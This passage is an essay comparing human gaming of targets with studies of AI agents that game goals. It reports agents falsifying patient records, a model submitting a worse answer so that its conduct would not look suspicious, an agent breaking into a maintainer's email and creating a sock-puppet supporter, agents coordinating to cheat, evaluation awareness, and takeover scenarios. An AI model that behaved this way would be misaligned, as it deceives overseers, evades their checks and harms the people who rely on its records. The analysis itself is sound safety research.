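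Köbis and colleagues also tried adding warnings. In one, they told the models that dishonesty violates principles of fairness and integrity, which summarised values that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic say they hold. In the die-roll task, GPT-4 usually stopped cheating after any of the warnings. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 mostly continued unless the researchers ended the user's instructions with an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls. The companies that built the models therefore officially opposed the dishonesty that users wanted. All four models date from 2023 or 2024, so the percentages may not hold for current ones.

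### Ordered to reach a number, or only pressed towards it

An agent may also cheat without being asked to. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) presents 40 workplace scenarios in which a performance measure conflicts with a rule. The figures here come from a 2026 revision that tested 12 models.

In one scenario, the agent has to invite 50 eligible patients a day to join a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 patients on file qualify. Its standing instructions are to recruit only people who meet the medical criteria. One model altered the records of the other 25 patients to make them appear eligible, and described this in its reasoning as correcting errors.

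Each scenario has two versions with the same files, tools and rules. In the "mandated" version the user orders the agent to ensure a result, while in the "incentivized" version the user only stresses how much depends on it. Four AI models scored each run from 0 to 5, and a median score of 3 or more counted as an intentional violation. The table gives results for six of the tested models.

| Model | Violations when pressed | Violations when ordered | Both versions | Its 2025 predecessor |
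|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 25.0% | 17.5% | 21.2% | 6.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 27.5% | 22.5% | 25.0% | 30.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 30.0% | 37.5% | 33.8% | 32.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.0% | 42.5% | 43.8% | 55.6% |
| Grok 4.20 | 56.4% | 69.2% | 62.8% | 40.0% |

An explicit order to break the rules made little difference. Across all 12 models, 473 pairs of runs have results for both versions. Agents broke the rules in 159 of these pairs (34 per cent) when ordered to and in 139 (29 per cent) when only pressured. In 109 pairs they broke them both times.

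One reason may be that the two versions sometimes differed very little. In a hospital scenario, the leadership "requires" a safety score of 98 in the milder prompt, and "we must ensure" it in the stronger one. The difference was clearer in other scenarios, such as one where passing a budget audit was "great but not mandatory". Li and colleagues' totals combine both kinds of scenario, so they probably understate the effect of a real difference in orders.

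The human's attitude is easier to judge in some versions than others. Someone who knows that only 30 patients qualify and still orders the agent to invite 50 wants the records falsified, even if the standing instructions forbid it. Someone who gives the same order without checking has missed the shortage. The US veterans' department did something similar when it banned false waiting times but set a 14-day goal that its hospitals could not meet. If the user only mentions the figure and would accept a lower one, the overseer comes much closer to opposing the gaming. Even then, a written ban is only weak evidence of opposition, and some scenarios deliberately included checks that were easy to fool.

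The agents often had enough information to recognise the problem. When Li and colleagues later asked each model to judge its own runs, the models classed 247 of the 298 violations as unethical. They may not have recognised the violations at the time, since the researchers later asked directly about misconduct and supplied a scoring guide. But the result makes ignorance of the rule a less likely explanation.

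Small changes in the setting also mattered. Agents checking whether experimental data met a statistical threshold broke the rules in 66.7 per cent of runs when preparing a journal article, but in only 4.5 per cent when preparing an application to renew a research grant. An overseer who tested an agent on grant applications would have had little warning that it might break the rules on a journal article.

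Newer models were not consistently safer. Violation rates rose in four of the nine product families that Li and colleagues compared and fell in five, but only the increases for Grok and GPT were clearly larger than chance would explain. Claude Opus 4.7 had no violations in 80 runs, but with only 40 scenarios its true rate could be as high as about 9 per cent. The scenarios are invented and no human verified the scores, so the percentages are more useful for comparing models than for predicting how often agents cheat at work.

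### Models trained to win over an audience

Li and colleagues tested finished models under pressure, whereas El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied the effects of pressure during training. They used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign speeches and social media posts. They instructed the models to stay true to the product description, the candidate's biography or the facts of a news article.

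A simulated audience of 20 characters, played by another model, chose between two versions of each message. El and Zou trained the writers on the versions that most of the audience preferred. A second method also trained the writers to predict the audience's comments. Neither method rewarded accuracy, and an invented detail could make a message more appealing. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention the material.

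Misconduct increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of misconduct that El and Zou examined. The table shows some results for the second method, based on 1,024 messages per task.

| Type of misconduct | Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading sales pitches | Llama | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Unsupported figures in campaign speeches | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% |
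| Unsupported figures in social media posts | Qwen | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Unsupported figures in social media posts | Llama | 7.78% | 5.53% |

El and Zou emphasise the relative increases, which can make small changes look large. The 14 per cent rise in misleading sales pitches is about three more pitches in 1,024. When their automated checker examined the untrained model's pitches three times, its count ranged from 18 to 26, so a difference of three could easily be noise. The rise for Qwen's social media posts, from about 17 to 49, is much more convincing.

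Their summary also pairs a 4.9-point gain in votes, which Llama achieved, with a 22.3 per cent rise in election disinformation, which came from a different model, Qwen. The version of Qwen that produced that rise gained only 2.4 points.

A second simulated audience, described by age, income and similar traits instead of short biographies, gave more mixed results. Populist language and misleading sales pitches still increased, but on average election disinformation did not change and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. The training made the messages more persuasive to real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitch in 520 of 925 choices. El and Zou did not test whether the false claims caused this preference.

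A company that trained a model this way would resemble Wells Fargo, which banned sales misconduct in writing but rewarded sales. If the company never compared the model's pitches with the product descriptions, it could not honestly claim to have opposed the deception, only to have missed it, even though it told the model to be truthful. The comparison would be easy, because El and Zou did it with an ordinary language model, although their checker missed some cases that human reviewers caught. A company that made the comparison, found more false claims and kept the model for its higher sales would have wanted those claims.

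### When the grader rewards something else

Developers also set targets for their own models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, an automated grader scores the results, and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. The score is a proxy for good work. As long as the grader rewards what the developer intends, a model that does what the developer intends behaves the same way as one that does whatever the grader rewards.

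Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from early and late in a single training run that included no safety training. They then trained some copies of each version on invented documents in which OpenAI's grader rewarded finishing a task at all costs while OpenAI's leaders demanded honesty, and other copies on documents in which these preferences were reversed.

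The researchers then made each model promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool. The model could complete its coding task only by breaking this promise.

| Version of o3 | Promises broken if the grader rewards finishing | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version therefore depended far more on what it had learned about the grader. It had already broken the promise at nearly the 87 per cent rate before reading any documents. The documents mainly made it much more honest when they described honesty as rewarded. The same pattern appeared in a second test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified a report for a regulator.

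Another part of the study tested matters of taste, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 coding tests, later versions increasingly followed the grader when its supposed preference conflicted with that of users or OpenAI's leaders. When users and leaders conflicted, the models' choices changed much less between versions. The models had apparently become more responsive to the grader rather than to any authority the documents described.

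This is still only one training run of one model, and the extra training could have changed the models in unintended ways. Højmark and colleagues found further support in another model, gpt-oss-120b, using a version that the AI safety organisation Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests. On one style choice in short programming tasks, the effect of the grader's supposed preference rose from 33 percentage points in the original model to 86 in the cheating one. For a second model, Kimi K2.5, the effect rose only from 2 to 15 points.

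In the scenario where OpenAI's leaders demand honesty, they oppose the lie, but the late model tells it anyway. In practice, responsibility is harder to assign because the same company usually states the rule and builds the grader. A developer that has not noticed that its grader rewards dishonesty has missed the problem, like the Lloyds managers who did not understand how lenient their bonus checks were. If it learns of the problem and leaves the grader unchanged because the model scores well, it wants the gaming, at least in the weak sense. OpenAI staff helped carry out and publish this study of their own model, which suggests a willingness to look for such problems.

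Concealment is stronger evidence that an agent is defying its developer. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's safety report on a Claude Mythos model, which obtained answers it had no permission to see, then submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This fits the fourth test for an opposed practice, because the model hid its conduct from the overseer. They also cite a June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. Using its standard agent software, METR detected more cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated.

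### A target for doubling output

Workplace evidence is less controlled, but the targets and jobs are real. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity within a year by using AI. The company measured productivity by the number of merged pull requests (accepted code changes) per engineer per month.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, examined 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers. Active developers wrote an average of 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI may not have caused the whole increase. The researchers also compared developers before and after they began using AI with colleagues in the same months, which gave a more cautious estimate of about 1.5 times as many.

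Engineers could have met such a target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, so He and colleagues ran four checks for gaming:

1. *Timing.* Output rose when each developer began using AI and kept rising with use, while the announcement of the target made little difference.
2. *Size.* The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, which is the opposite of what splitting would produce.
3. *Type of work.* New features and bug fixes increased faster than pull requests overall, so routine changes did not account for the growth.
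4. *Hours.* Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain.

These checks make simple gaming unlikely, but they don't show how useful the added code was. The size check is weaker than it would have been a few years ago, because AI makes it easy to lengthen a change.

Human review, which the target left out, declined. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that received a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. Automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The company did not later reverse a larger share of changes, so there is no sign of a sudden fall in quality. But reversals don't reveal code that works today and will be hard to maintain.

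This looks like the early stage of neglect, but it may be a sensible use of automated reviewers. The company openly moved work to them and gave the researchers its records, so its managers knew about the change. We would need to know whether automated reviewers catch the same faults as human reviewers to judge whether the managers accepted worse code in return for a higher count.

Using AI does not always lead to less human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) compared pull requests at 224 organisations that develop open-source AI software. Humans typically reviewed a smaller share of the pull requests with traces of AI use than of those without, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that it had more to do with who submitted the code than with AI use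 itself.

### From code written to software used

A measure of activity can rise much faster than final output without anyone gaming it. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar ones who had not, and counted commits, the changes developers save to a project. Tools that autocomplete code raised commits by 40 per cent. Adding interactive coding agents brought the total increase to 140 per cent, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180 per cent.

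Far less of this work reached users. According to MIT Sloan, the developers started 50 per cent more projects and published 30 per cent more releases. Demirer and colleagues also found a moderate increase in new apps in four large app marketplaces, but no increase in total use.

Their explanation is that people still have to do other parts of the work, and AI is a poor substitute for them there. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one is of limited use without more of the other. If both matter equally, a standard formula with that elasticity is

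output = (½ × AI⁻³ + ½ × human⁻³)^(−1/3)

If both inputs start at 1, output is also 1. With human effort unchanged, raising the AI input by 180 per cent, to 2.8, increases output by only about 24 per cent, and even an unlimited amount of AI work would increase it by only 26 per cent. The equal weights are an assumption, and commits are a rough measure of the AI input, but the example shows how honest work could produce a gap of roughly the size Demirer and colleagues found.

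The gap between commits and releases would matter more if employers paid developers per commit. A manager who looked only at commits would see output almost triple and could miss the much smaller rise in releases. Researchers could test whether gaming added to the gap by comparing developers who are rewarded for commits with similar developers who are not.

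## What the human cases suggest about economies run largely by AI

In 2019 Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop the training of AI models on people's ratings of their answers, argued that AI would make measurable goals much easier to pursue than unmeasurable ones. A campaign can count votes, so it can learn by trial and error which message wins them, but it can't learn in the same way whether a vote will lead to the kind of society the voter wants. Machine learning largely consists of trying many things and repeating what scored well, so it should improve faster at winning votes than at helping people decide how to vote.

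Clarke (2020) sets out the steps of the argument in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*. People design proxies for what they care about and use AI systems to pursue them in business, policing and law-making. The systems gradually take over the decisions. Eventually the proxies stop tracking what people want, but by then nobody can take back control. A police service run this way might report less crime and greater public confidence every year, whether or not the streets were safer. The harm in this story is that humanity permanently loses some of its ability to choose its own future, even though AI does not kill anyone.

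The overseers in this story miss the gaming at first, because they choose the proxies in good faith and can't see where the proxies fail. Their position changes if they later learn of the problem and keep the systems anyway.

### The vinegar diet and other objections

On one view, people explore what a new technology can do, find its limits and stop there, because they usually notice when it gives absurd answers. In the late 1940s the mathematician George Dantzig invented a practical method for solving a large class of planning problems, and he later used it to plan his own diet. The computer's first menu included 500 gallons of vinegar. He took vinegar off the list of foods, and the next menu contained 200 stock cubes a day. After a few more attempts he settled for a common-sense diet.

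But Dantzig could safely ignore the menu. An AI system that acts on its own may do harm before anyone reads its plan, and its mistakes may be harder to spot than 500 gallons of vinegar on a menu. Clarke also points out that Christiano's story assumes AI is responsible for a very large share of the economy, which was never true of earlier tools. And noticing a bad result isn't always enough to fix its cause, as with the Soviet glass quotas.

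Another objection is that machine learning has other weaknesses, such as needing a lot of data and being poor at working out causes, so it is unclear why measurement should matter most. One answer is that better systems may overcome those weaknesses, but developers will still need some score to train on. This is plausible, but it assumes that developers won't find good ways to train AI on goals that are hard to measure.

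There was also little sign of the problem in 2019. Clarke's example was software that predicts crime, which American police forces kept using although it was biased against people of colour. Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on AI alignment, doubted that this was a clear case, and asked whether people would prefer the alternative of more crime, higher costs and purely human bias. Clarke accepted the point, but added that using the software might set a precedent that was hard to reverse. The experiments with AI agents now provide better evidence that AI systems game targets, but not that a whole economy is drifting away from what people want.

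### Five ways the failure could last

A bad proxy does limited harm if people can replace it, so Clarke describes five mechanisms that could stop them. The mechanisms divide fairly clearly by who is responsible, though Clarke does not sort them that way.

| Mechanism | What happens | Whose failure it is |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | Anyone who gives up a profitable AI system falls behind | Overseers who see the harm but would lose by stopping |
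| Capture | People who profit from the systems lobby against limits | Overseers who want the number |
| Ambiguity | Every measured result improves, so critics have little evidence | Overseers who cannot check |
| Dependency | People lose the skills they would need to take over | Overseers who know but can no longer act |
| Opposition | AI systems hide problems or resist changes to their goals | AI systems, whether or not they have long-term aims |

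The human cases contain examples of both competition, in the rival meat pledges of Riazan and Kirov, and ambiguity, in Chicago's rising test scores.

An obedient AI system with a badly chosen target could game it in ways the people in charge oppose, without plotting against anyone. Clarke imagines an AI police service whose only goal is to minimise complaints by the end of each day. It might offer better protection to people who don't complain.

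Shah thought dependency and opposition were the most important of the five reasons to expect a permanent failure. He was also impressed by Clarke's comparison with the colonisation of New Zealand. Individual Māori tribes gained from trading land for guns and tools, and the Musket Wars devastated tribes without guns. In 1848 the British bought more than 30 per cent of the country for about 225,000 New Zealand dollars in today's money. Once established, they broke agreements, confiscated land and waged war. The comparison shows how trades that benefit each tribe can ruin all of them. But the British had their own aims from the start, so it is more relevant to the danger of AI systems with their own aims than to faulty measures.

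### Losing influence without a rebellion

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose control without an AI rebellion or a sudden jump in what AI can do. They argue that economies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they depended on people's work and participation. A government that raises most of its revenue from AI companies, for example, has less reason to listen to its citizens. In this account, the people in charge mostly want growth, revenue or security, and either accept the loss of human influence as a side effect or don't notice it.

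An AI adviser that served its user well would warn about this and help people to organise against it. If people lost their influence anyway, either the advisers were not well aligned or people ignored them. The human cases make the second explanation easy to believe, since Wells Fargo's executives received good advice about their sales goals for years and kept the goals. Advice also does little about competition, because a company that follows it alone may lose business.

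In *Will AI Harm Us?*, Skorburg (2026) also worries more about gradual change than a takeover. He thinks AI agents are currently too unreliable for a takeover, and that most ways of making them reliable involve rebuilding human work around what AI can do. English GP surgeries did something similar on a small scale when they reorganised appointments around the 48-hour target.

### Christiano's warning in 2026

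Christiano returned to the subject in November 2026 in three public lectures in Toronto, one each on alignment, oversight and governance (AI Safety Foundation, *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026*). By then his main concern was AI systems that pursue goals of their own. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he defined a takeover as a situation where such systems "call the shots" and even the US president could not stop them. He put the chance of this within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible, and somewhat lower if governments slow it down.

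In an interview with Patel (2026), Paul Christiano put the risk for the next year closer to 10 per cent than 1 per cent. This is one expert's judgement, and the human cases provide no way to check it.

Christiano explained the link between gaming and takeover more clearly in an earlier talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*. When people don't understand a task well enough to judge how an AI system does it, they train the system on results. It can then score well by corrupting the measurements. It might flatter the person who rates it, write code that defeats the tests, or falsify the logs that people check afterwards. If people catch one of these tricks and give it a low score, the system may learn to behave well, or it may learn to avoid only the tricks that people are likely to catch. Christiano said it was unclear which it would learn. In the extreme case, the system's surest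 way to protect a high score is to prevent humans from ever changing it.

In *'Sock puppets'*, Field (2026) reports an example from the lectures. During an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent based on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub to complete a challenge. When a human maintainer got in the way, the agent hid evidence, broke into the maintainer's email and created a second agent that posed as a user and supported its request. By the fourth test, this looks like gaming that the overseer opposed, because the agent hid its conduct from people who would have stopped it. However, Field's account is a journalist's summary of a lecture and doesn't say what instructions the agent had.

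### Short-sighted people or misaligned AI

One view is that human short-termism is the main cause of the damage. On this view, companies and governments choose targets that bring quick results, any that stop lose out to competitors, and AI only speeds up the process. The opposing view is that such mistakes last only if AI systems resist correction, because people can change a bad target when the system obeys them. YouTube, for instance, once recommended videos to maximise clicks and later began to train its recommendations on viewers' feedback.

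The human cases support the first view more than its critics allow, because they show that short-termism can keep a bad target in place for a long time. The Soviet bonus for reaching 100 per cent of the plan survived decades of complaints about its effects, even though no machine was resisting correction. At Wells Fargo, people who profited from the sales goals defended them for more than ten years.

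A bad target's permanence is harder to explain if AI systems don't resist change. Each of the human arrangements eventually changed or ended, often because someone with no reason to defend it gained power. For a bad target to last indefinitely, something would have to prevent every such change. Resistance by AI systems could do that, and perhaps complete dependence on them could too, so Shah's choice of mechanisms seems sound.

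One way to tell whether people or misaligned AI systems are causing the gaming is to see how each responds when someone with authority changes the target. If the systems adopt the new target but managers lobby to restore the old one, the problem is human. If managers accept the change but the systems keep pursuing the old measure or fake the new one, the problem is misalignment. Both could happen at once, since managers who profit from the old figures would have little reason to report that their systems were faking the new ones.

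### Effort and conscience

Cheating took work for the teachers who altered answer sheets and the schedulers who re-entered dates. An AI agent could make thousands of such changes in minutes, so effort will probably limit cheating much less.

But AI also makes it easier to meet targets honestly, which reduces the need to cheat. The veterans' hospitals might have falsified fewer waiting times if they'd had more appointments to offer, and the software company doubled its engineers' output without obvious gaming. The need to cheat may return if the overseer raises the target after each success, as the ratchet effect would predict.

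Conscience limited gaming in two ways. Some people refused dishonest orders, and many cared enough about their work to do useful things that nobody measured. In delegation experiments by Köbis and colleagues, AI models refused fewer dishonest requests than people did, which is direct evidence that the first protection can weaken when AI does the work.

The second protection is that managers can care about more than profit. *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show why a firm might hire such a manager. The firm can then reward profit heavily without distorting the manager's decisions, because the reward offsets the manager's concern for other goals.

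A simpler example, adapted from Holmstrom and Milgrom's teacher, shows what could go wrong when AI replaces such a person. Suppose a teacher gets satisfaction worth £10 from an hour spent encouraging curiosity, and none from an hour of test preparation. A bonus of up to £10 an hour for test preparation would not make the teacher neglect curiosity. If the school gives the work to an AI tutor trained only to raise scores, even a tiny reward for scores is enough to make the tutor neglect it. Targets that worked tolerably well with teachers could therefore produce much worse results after AI replaced them.

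Developers can train AI systems to have scruples, and every copy of a model then has them. Claude Opus 4.7 broke no rules in 80 runs of the workplace tests described earlier, while other models broke them in more than a third. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay first written for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) judges most current models to be fairly well aligned but remains very worried about future ones. Conscience could therefore restrain AI systems more than it did human staff, but this depends on what developers choose to train for and whether the training works.

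### Whistle-blowers and accomplices

Several of the human cases came to light because someone inside the organisation complained. If AI systems replace clerks, nurses and analysts, fewer people will be in a position to notice when targets are gamed. An AI system has no salary to lose, so it might report wrongdoing more readily than an employee with a family to support. But its overseer can tell it to stay silent, cut its access to outsiders or replace it with a different model. None of the experiments described earlier tested whether an agent would report a dishonest overseer, so the evidence is very thin.

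Outsiders would still complain, as the residents of Chelyabinsk's unfinished flats did, but the people in charge can ignore them.

The need for accomplices may be the limit that AI changes most. The Soviet joint ventures involved more than twelve people on average, any of whom might have talked. If each of 12 people independently has a 5 per cent chance of reporting a fraud, the chance that all of them stay silent is

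0.95¹² = 54%

If 12 copies of one AI model do the same jobs, they may all make the same choice. If they do, and there is a 5 per cent chance that the model is the kind that reports fraud, there is a 95 per cent chance that no copy reports it. These percentages are invented, and real copies would not always behave alike, because they would see different information. But adding copies still protects much less against unreported fraud than adding people does.

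Recent incidents suggest that AI agents can also recruit accomplices. The Claude agent that Christiano described created its own supporter. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), a review of the year since the book of that name appeared, reports that groups of agents inside OpenAI coordinated to cheat on tasks during the summer of 2026. All three writers have long warned that AI is likely to be catastrophic, and their summary is brief, so it is better evidence that agents coordinate than of how often they do.

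### Shortages that exposed false reports

False figures were hardest to sustain when someone was waiting for the goods. The potatoes expected in eastern Ukraine never arrived because they existed only on paper, and Riazan ran out of cattle. AI will not change this much for food, housing or electricity, because people will still be able to see whether they have them.

It could change a lot for advice, software, research and other work that customers can't easily judge. In his earlier talk, Christiano expected AI systems to do most of the monitoring of other AI systems, and few people to understand the most important industries. If the buyer is an AI system that is itself judged by a proxy, it may accept worthless work as readily as Soviet customers accepted defective goods to stay on good terms with their suppliers.

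Measures of final use can partly replace shortages as a check. For example, Demirer and colleagues compared code changes with software releases and app use. But use is also a proxy, and a company could game it by making its products addictive.

### What logs and repeated tests can add

AI work has some advantages for an honest inspector. A company can record every instruction and action, and an inspector can run the same task again on a copy of the agent, which is impossible with a bank clerk. Suppose an agent cheats in 3 per cent of tasks. The chance of catching it at least once in 100 independent tests is

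1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ = 95%

This works only if the agent behaves the same way in tests as it does at work. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that Christiano said in one of the lectures that AI systems can tell when someone is testing them and already adjust to what they think the evaluator is looking for. If the agent recognises 90 of the 100 tests and behaves well in those, only the other ten can expose it, and the chance of catching it falls to 26 per cent.

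Researchers disagree about whether AI systems will be easier to understand than the people they replace. Clarke argues that human institutions are fairly easy to interpret, so people who tamper with measurements tend to get caught. The example is CompStat, a system that American police departments use to track crime. At one point reported crime in New York was down by 80 per cent, while officers said in interviews that the real fall was about 40 per cent. (Clarke took these figures from a podcast.)

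Shah replied that machine learning systems are far easier to interpret than people, because researchers can inspect their inner workings. He conceded that a single system replacing a whole institution would probably be harder to understand than the institution. Another commenter, Ofer, objected that it is easier to find out why a newspaper editor put a story on the front page than why Facebook's software showed someone a post, because people can question the editor. Shah expected AI systems to work in separate units that communicate in ordinary language, so people could read their messages. Companies that use agents this way already have such messages, but competition could push them towards faster methods that people can't follow.

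The human cases suggest that a more basic problem is an overseer who would rather not know, and who can therefore leave even an easy check unused, as the veterans' department did with parts of its audit trail.

### Obedient AI and overseers who want the number

More than half of the human cases were classified as ones in which the overseer wanted or tolerated the gaming at least some of the time. An AI agent that did exactly what such an overseer wanted would game the target too, faster and with fewer refusals. Obedient AI is therefore a smaller part of the remedy than it would be if most of the gaming had been defiance.

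The earlier incentive model can show how much this might matter. Gaming equals k(b − pF), where *k* is the ease of gaming, *b* the pay per unit and *pF* the expected penalty. Suppose *b* is 1 and a hospital's use of AI makes gaming four times as easy, raising *k* from 0.5 to 2.

| Ease of gaming | No audits | Audits with pF = 0.8 | Better audits with pF = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.5 (people) | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.025 |
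| k = 2 (with AI) | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

An overseer who opposes gaming can cancel AI's effect on it by improving audits, which cheap logging should make possible. If the overseer runs no audits, gaming rises from 0.5 to 2.0. AI therefore widens the gap in gaming between organisations with and without audits. The model leaves out any increase in honest work, and nobody knows the value of *k* for people or for AI.

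Aligning AI with "the overseer" also raises the question of which overseer. At the Phoenix veterans' hospital, an agent loyal to the director would have kept new patients off the official list. An agent loyal to headquarters might have followed the 2010 memorandum and refused to do this, at least until headquarters stopped checking. An agent that put the patients first would have refused throughout. An agent could therefore be perfectly aligned with the director or headquarters and still conceal that veterans were waiting for months.

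For this reason, rules that bind an agent whatever its user wants seem more useful than obedience alone against gaming that the people in charge want. Such rules could forbid the agent to falsify a record or hide one from an auditor. They would not stop gaming that needs no false record, such as cancelling follow-up appointments to see new patients sooner. Developers would also have to be willing to lose customers who wanted a more compliant product.

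When managers work through AI, it may be easier to prove that they wanted the gaming. Managers at Wells Fargo rarely had to order cheating explicitly, whereas a manager who instructs an AI agent usually leaves a written prompt. But people in the dice experiments cheated most when they could set only a general goal, and an investigator could learn little about what a manager knew from a prompt such as "reach 98 per cent".

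### Whether institutions would still correct themselves

The human record is more encouraging than a list of scandals suggests, because measurement did not ruin most of the institutions involved. The Soviet government changed the unit for its glass targets, the veterans' department took its waiting-time goal out of managers' contracts, Georgia exposed the cheating in Atlanta and Wells Fargo abandoned its sales goals. English hospitals gamed their targets but still treated patients sooner.

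Correction was slow, however. About ten years passed between the first newspaper report on Atlanta's scores and the state investigators' findings, and nine between the inspector general's first audit of veterans' waits and the end of the 14-day goal. Clarke thinks people may ignore the warning signs if AI changes society very slowly, as many did with climate change, and that the first serious warning may come too late if the change is very fast. Clarke suggests preparing institutions by agreeing in advance on what early warnings would look like.

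According to Patel, Christiano thinks better graders and fixes for individual cases of gaming will help for the next few generations of models. But he gives no single current method more than a 50% chance of keeping a superintelligent system under control.

The corrections also depended on people who gained nothing from the false figures, such as reporters, inspectors, prosecutors and voters. They could understand the evidence once they had it, and they had the power to act. Kulveit and colleagues' argument is worrying mainly because they give reasons to expect that power to shrink. AI could also make it harder for people to understand what is happening. Gibbs quotes Christiano's warning that an AI system resisting a shutdown could recruit human allies and spread confusion, so that an ordinary person could not tell whether the trouble came from the AI, a government or a technology company.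 Records of who instructed which system would help to identify the source, if someone independent kept them where neither the overseer nor the AI could alter them.
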